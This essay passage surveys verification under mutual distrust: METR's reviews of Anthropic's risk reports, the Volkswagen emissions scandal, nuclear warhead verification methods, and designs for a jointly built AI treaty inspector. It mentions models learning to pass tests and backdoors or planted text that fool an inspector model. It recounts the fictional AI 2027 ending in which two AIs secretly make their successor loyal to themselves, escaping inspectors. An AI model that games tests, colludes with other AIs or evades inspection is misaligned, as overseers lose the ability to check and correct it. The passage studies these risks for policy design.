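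Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The veto didn't prevent this criticism, but the public might not hear of a review that Anthropic blocked.

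The public had a redacted version of the risk report. The reviewers saw examples missing from that version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had by then agreed to different terms for future work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

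Anthropic soon used that right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. But METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. The *Cerebras* protocol treats proprietary prompts in much the same way.

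The October review had no redactions but relied on one document, while the November assessment had many but drew on far more evidence. Counting redactions would therefore make the October review look more open. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the wider access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic may not have welcomed.

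Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point seems the strongest, because better disclosure would not fix it. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the existing tests. Until such methods exist, the company's own claims will largely determine what an evaluator examines.

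### How much say the audited side should have

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is an argument for giving an audited company no say in the test. The company has an incentive to make the test easier, and each detail it learns helps it prepare.

But an auditor working alone can easily produce a meaningless result. Suppose the lender's database uses the same code for refused and withdrawn applications. An auditor who doesn't know this could report a gap in approvals that comes from a difference in how often applicants withdraw. OpenAI left out one group of its usual tests because Claude organises its instructions differently, and a low score on them would have been weak evidence about Claude's safety.

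The company can contribute this knowledge without choosing the test items. It can explain its codes, comment on the method and point out a broken question. The auditor should ask for these comments before the test, because an objection made after a bad result is harder to trust. The company should not be able to pick the sample, block the report or move the pass mark once it knows its score.

Many auditors also need the company's permission to see anything, so an auditor who insists on total control may be unable to do the audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) depended on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* lists real cases in which auditors had to wait for access or never got it.

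An audit that reveals less about the model can be easier for the company to accept. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the auditor submit one person from each group together and never see the model's decision on any one of them. The auditor can still measure unequal treatment, but reconstructing the model, which may be the company's main worry, becomes much harder.

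An auditor with legal power can demand more. Volkswagen spent over a year blaming its cars' high emissions on the road on technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

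## Arms control: building the measuring system together

US regulators could pressure Volkswagen because it needed their approval to sell cars. Nobody has that power over a nuclear-armed state, so inspectors can examine its warheads only with equipment and methods that it accepts.

Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem. The United States and Russia limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide, and did not check what was inside the warheads. New START, the last treaty of this kind, expired in February 2026. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage, which are not mounted on missiles or bombers that inspectors could count. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with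 another state.

Suppose a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads. It could present 100 dummies, let inspectors watch technicians take them apart, and keep the real warheads. The inspectors therefore need to know that each object is genuine before dismantling starts. The best evidence is the object's radiation, which can show what materials it contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. But the host state (the holder, in this case) has to keep those facts secret because they could help another country build smaller weapons, and many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing them.

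### A light instead of a measurement

An information barrier lets equipment take the revealing measurement but shows people only the conclusion. The barrier that Britain and Norway built together works roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether the plutonium in a container is weapons grade, and on a threshold for answering it.
2. A detector outside the closed container records gamma rays, whose energies depend on which isotopes are inside.
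3. A processor uses those energies to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.
4. It compares the ratio with the threshold.
5. The equipment shows a pass or a fail, and nobody sees the ratio or the gamma-ray data.

The host must be sure that nothing except the answer gets out, whether through a fault or a hidden transmitter. Arms controllers call this check certification. The inspectors must be sure that the answer is genuine and that the host has no hidden switch for producing a pass. This check is called authentication. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no system had satisfied both sides after almost thirty years of research.

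It is hard to assure the inspectors that the equipment hasn't been tampered with while also protecting the host's secrets. The inspectors would learn most by taking the equipment apart after it has measured a warhead, but by then it may contain those secrets. If they examine it beforehand and then leave it in the host's building, the host could alter it.

The plutonium ratio is an attribute, a property that any real warhead of that type should have. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have fixed the thresholds for an attribute test, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will go undetected. If the test requires at least 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, a host could put 2 kilograms in a steel can and keep the rest of the warhead.

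Inspectors can instead compare each object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead they already believe to be real. They might choose that warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm those with dummies. This method is much harder to cheat, but the template is secret and somebody has to store it.

### Designing with the other side

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried joint design in the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002). They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from weapons without learning its exact composition. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists the three attributes their system checked behind a barrier: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three parties helped with the initial design, the US paid for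 the final system, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it.

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke 2010), from the US weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, describes the collaboration. The host's first priority was to protect its secrets and its second was to show that it had kept its promises, while the inspecting side mainly wanted to know whether it had kept them. Luke assumes that the host will supply the equipment even if both sides design it together, because everything in the host's facilities has to meet the host's own safety and security rules. The Americans therefore insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples whose composition was already known.

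Testing the equipment on known samples shows that it can give correct results, but not that it will do so when the host presents a warhead. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, met emissions limits in laboratory tests but exceeded them on the road.

Luke credits the progress to the task's narrow scope. Both sides had agreed on the three attributes and assumed that a barrier was necessary, so the Russians did not have to explain which facts were sensitive or why. The experts met twice a year at first and held monthly calls, but Luke still thinks they should have talked more. The project also took so long that staff turnover caused delays.

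In a separate US demonstration, a Russian delegation chose which sample the Americans would measure a second time. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the hosts also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and that the visitors could examine the equipment once it was off. But the system used five computers, according to Kütt and Glaser, and the visitors could not tell what those computers were doing by looking at them.

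Britain and Norway began their joint project in 2007. It was the first between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them, so the British could not share anything that might help Norway build a bomb. The team used standard commercial components, and in 2012 it tested the barrier on plutonium samples in Scotland. It also wrote two versions of the software that did the same mathematics, one in a high-level programming language and one in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out. The team wanted to learn which was easier to authenticate. The two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recommends that future partners agree on a full specification covering the data, the analysis, the hardware and the software. It describes the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

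A practice inspection in 2010 showed why good equipment is not enough. British staff played the hosts, from the fictional country of Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. They also described the facility in ambiguous terms that the inspectors misunderstood. The inspectors left without a clear picture of the site and could not work out where to put the detector or how the hosts might fool it.

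The two governments distinguish trust, a state's belief that its partner will behave well, from confidence, its belief that it would notice cheating. A state can have either without the other. The governments argue that verification has to produce high confidence however much the two sides trust each other.

### Equipment simple enough to check

Kütt and Glaser built their barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped every circuit and built a working copy out of separate transistors, so both sides can know exactly what it should do. The processor also dates from the 1970s, before anyone could have planned a hidden flaw to defeat this kind of warhead inspection.

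The computer sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges, then compares the counts with a template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count for the inspected object in range i, and Tᵢ is the count for the template. If the template has 400 counts in one range, an object with 420 adds 1 to the total, and an object with 500 adds 25. The object fails if the total is above the agreed limit. The prototype took two to three minutes to detect subtle differences between test sources, and its measurements were about as good as those of a modern detector system.

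Kowitt and colleagues went further and used no digital logic. Their circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal. The team sent neutrons through highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, and then through depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The circuit counted neutrons in two brief time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and one in which it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six times the measurement error.

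These were thin plates, and a real warhead has a much more complicated shape. The two sides would also have to check the detector, the cables and the power supply. To ask a different question, somebody would have to adjust the circuit by hand.

### Taking the other copies apart

Inspectors cannot take home equipment that has measured a warhead, but they can take home unused copies of it. Suppose the host supplies ten devices that should be identical. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and cut open the other nine. If the host has tampered with one device, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it for the measurement. Tampering with more doesn't help, because the inspectors would always cut open at least one of the altered devices.

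The host may have the opposite worry if the inspectors supply the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors bring n copies, that the host destroys all but two while checking them, and that both sides then use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

This formula gives the chance that two particular copies both survive, which is 1 in 45 for ten copies. If a single altered copy were enough, for example because it secretly recorded data, its chance of surviving would be 2 ÷ n, or 1 in 5 for ten copies.

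Both calculations assume that an inspector who takes a device apart would notice the alteration. That is plausible for a circuit with 500 large parts. But a modern chip has features too small for X-ray imaging to show, so an inspector could cut open all nine spare devices and still miss a circuit hidden in every one.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes an inspection method that never records the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. Say each cup contains 37. Alice secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup she must empty into which bucket.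 He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket, the total he expected, so he learns only that the cups match.

Suppose instead that the second cup contains 30 marbles. Alice could put 63 in one bucket and 70 in the other and hope Bob pairs them the way she needs. If he does the opposite, he counts 107 and 93. She has a 50% chance of escaping detection once, but less than a 0.1% chance of escaping it ten times in a row.

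In warhead inspections, the cups represent a trusted reference warhead and the object under inspection, and the marbles represent neutrons. The host prepares two sets of detectors and preloads each detector with the count needed to bring them all to the same total. The inspectors decide which set goes with which object. If the objects match, every detector shows the count it would have shown with nothing in the beam.

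Random variation must not reveal the secret either. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and about 300 neutrons pass through the warhead to one detector. If the host preloaded exactly 700 counts, only the 300 would vary from one test to the next, typically by about √300 ≈ 17. After enough tests, inspectors could infer the 300 from that variation. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies and the total count typically varies by about √1,000 ≈ 32, the same as with an empty beam.

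Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Their seven detectors contained a gel in which neutrons make visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. A matching arrangement gave a flat result, within the expected noise. Three of the four fakes differed so much that chance would produce such a result less than once in a quadrillion tests. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance would produce about once in 77 tests. Two states would need to agree beforehand whether to treat such a result as a failure or a reason to test again.

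They also calculated the odds for a bold cheat who presents nine identical fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead. The host prepares nine preloads to match the fakes and one to match the reference, and it escapes if the inspectors happen to give the reference the right one, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If they don't, a measurement that misses 10% of mismatches still gives the host some hope:

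0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A second independent round would cut that 19% chance to under 4%.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, raised several practical objections in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The method shows only that objects match, so without a reference warhead that the inspectors trust, the objects could all be identical empty containers. A computer can repeat a test quickly, but repeating one with a warhead may take hours. The secret is also safe only while everything works. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the bare preload and could work out the warhead's profile from it. A slight misalignment could reveal the warhead's outline.

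The same property discourages cheating, because a host that presents a fake also risks exposing its preloads. But an accident can harm the host just as severely, much as an honest mistake in the critical points protocol can send the plaintiffs the whole collection.

Sandia later developed a system that needs no secret preload. Two objects stand on opposite sides of one detector, and a patterned screen rotates around the detector. One half of the screen is the inverse of the other, so whenever the screen blocks part of the radiation from the first object, it lets through the corresponding part from the second. If the objects are identical, the total count stays constant. According to the final summary of the project, called COGNIZANT (Marleau, 2025), the team tested two versions in August 2025 at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, on two assemblies resembling warheads without their explosives.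 The systems could tell a matching pair from a mismatched one. Since the team measured only two assemblies, the matching pair was presumably two measurements of the same object, which the plan allowed.

In designs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the host puts a metal foil of secret composition in the beam. The inspectors measure the reference and the candidate through the same foil and compare the results, but they can't separate the foil's effect from the warhead's. Vavrek (2017) used this method to distinguish stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a neutron beam can also work.

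A system that gives only one number per measurement can still leak information about an object if inspectors may take many measurements. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) developed a method for reconstructing an object from a series of single-number X-ray readings. They left out the foil used in the MIT design, so they have not broken that design, but it would still be wise for a treaty to limit the number of readings.

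### What an agreement on AI would have to check

States might agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, or to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The state that has to show compliance is called the prover, or holder, and the state that checks is called the verifier, or seeker. If the agreement binds both states, each is both prover and verifier.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four goals for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months:

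- confirm that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work;
- confirm that those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test;
- account for everything else that the known data centres did;
- rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

They propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips run. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure a data centre's electricity use. If that implies 100 days of full-scale work and the declared projects explain only 80, the verifier can ask about the other 20. The last three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

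Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a small, loyal team could evade all three, because few people would know anything to report.

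Researchers are still working out the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures before moving to a full agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether scientists are doing forbidden research, including automated code reviews and sting operations. Checking research may be harder than checking large training runs, because scientists can develop a promising idea without a building full of chips. A government would still have to persuade its rival to accept any of these researchers' proposals.

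### An inspector that can forget

A warhead barrier compares measurements with a fixed standard, but to find out whether a laboratory is doing forbidden research, somebody has to read its code, plans and messages and judge what they show. A foreign expert who did this would remember the laboratory's best ideas. An AI inspector could read the same files, give the kind of answer both sides had agreed on, and then have its memory erased.

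The proposal by Shumailov and colleagues for a regulator and a business would extend easily to two states. Both would approve a model, its instructions and a short list of questions, such as "Did this laboratory train any undeclared model above the agreed size?" The model would run in a sealed facility that both sides guard. It would read each state's files separately and answer only yes or no. Researchers working on warhead verification are also starting to use AI. Kowitt and colleagues cite a study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge protocol.

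Certification would mean making sure that only those answers leave the facility. As in a document review, the questions would have to stay fixed, because a verifier who could choose them freely could use twenty yes-or-no answers to distinguish among about a million possibilities. The treaty should also limit how often the verifier may ask the questions, and the answers should come out at fixed times, because a delay could reveal information.

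A state that fails the inspection will want to know why. The facility could give the inspector's reasons to that state alone, because the reasons mostly concern secrets that state already has. The state could then correct a misunderstanding or point out a missing file, while its rival would see only the verdict.

Authentication would be much harder. The prover chooses which files to upload and can plant text in them to mislead the model, and the inspector cannot read files from an undeclared data centre. A simpler check is better when it is sufficient. If the verifier only needs to know that a state is using the same model that passed a safety test, it can compare fingerprints of the two files without having an AI read anything. Warhead inspectors cannot do this, because no two genuine warheads are exactly alike.

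### Building the inspector together

Two states that wanted a joint AI inspector would have to agree on much more than its prompt:

| Part | How one side could abuse it | What both sides could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples that teach the model to overlook certain projects | Review the full set and let either side remove items |
| Weights | Substitute another model after approval | Record a fingerprint and repeat parts of the training |
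| Instructions | Word a rule so that it misses one state's work | Negotiate the text and test it on invented cases |
| Hardware | Hide a circuit that leaks files or changes answers | Pick chips at random from a large batch and take others apart |

The weights would be the hardest part to check. A model with 400 billion parameters has nearly a hundred million times as many parameters as the 6502 has transistors. Engineers can trace what each transistor does, but nobody can do this for every parameter of a large model. Some backdoors would also escape any practical test. The two states could repeat the training on the same data and confirm that it produced the same weights, but they still would not know what the model had learned from that data.

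There is also no precise specification to check the model against. The British and Norwegian teams could both calculate whether a ratio was above a threshold, but two states may sincerely disagree about whether a piece of code counts as forbidden research. Even an honest model could therefore give an answer that one of them rejects.

Like litigants, the two states could choose a model that was public before their negotiations began, but this would help less than choosing an old processor. The Apple IIe could do its job about as well as modern equipment because the job was simple, but an old model would probably be worse at interpreting a new laboratory's work and easier to fool. A company in one of the two states may also have built the model.

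Each state could instead build its own inspector model, and both models could read the same files in the sealed facility. If both report a pass, the verifying state can rely on its own model's result. If they disagree, human inspectors could investigate under rules agreed in advance. Neither state would have to trust its rival's model, but both would have to trust the facility not to leak secrets. However, a state could make its own model report false violations to force more intrusive inspections, so the treaty would need to limit how often disagreements could trigger them.

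The two states would also have to plan for the end of the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons perhaps the closest precedent. START ran for 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A departing state would want proof that the sealed facility had erased its files, and its rival might want one last inspection first.

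*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how joint design could fail. In one of its two endings, the United States and China agree to replace their rival AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to balance their interests and enforce the peace. Inspectors from both countries watch as new chips that can run only this system replace the old ones. But the two existing AIs design Consensus-1, and both secretly have their own aims, so they make it loyal to themselves instead of to either country. The inspectors cannot detect this because they can check only the chips, not the goals of the system running on them.
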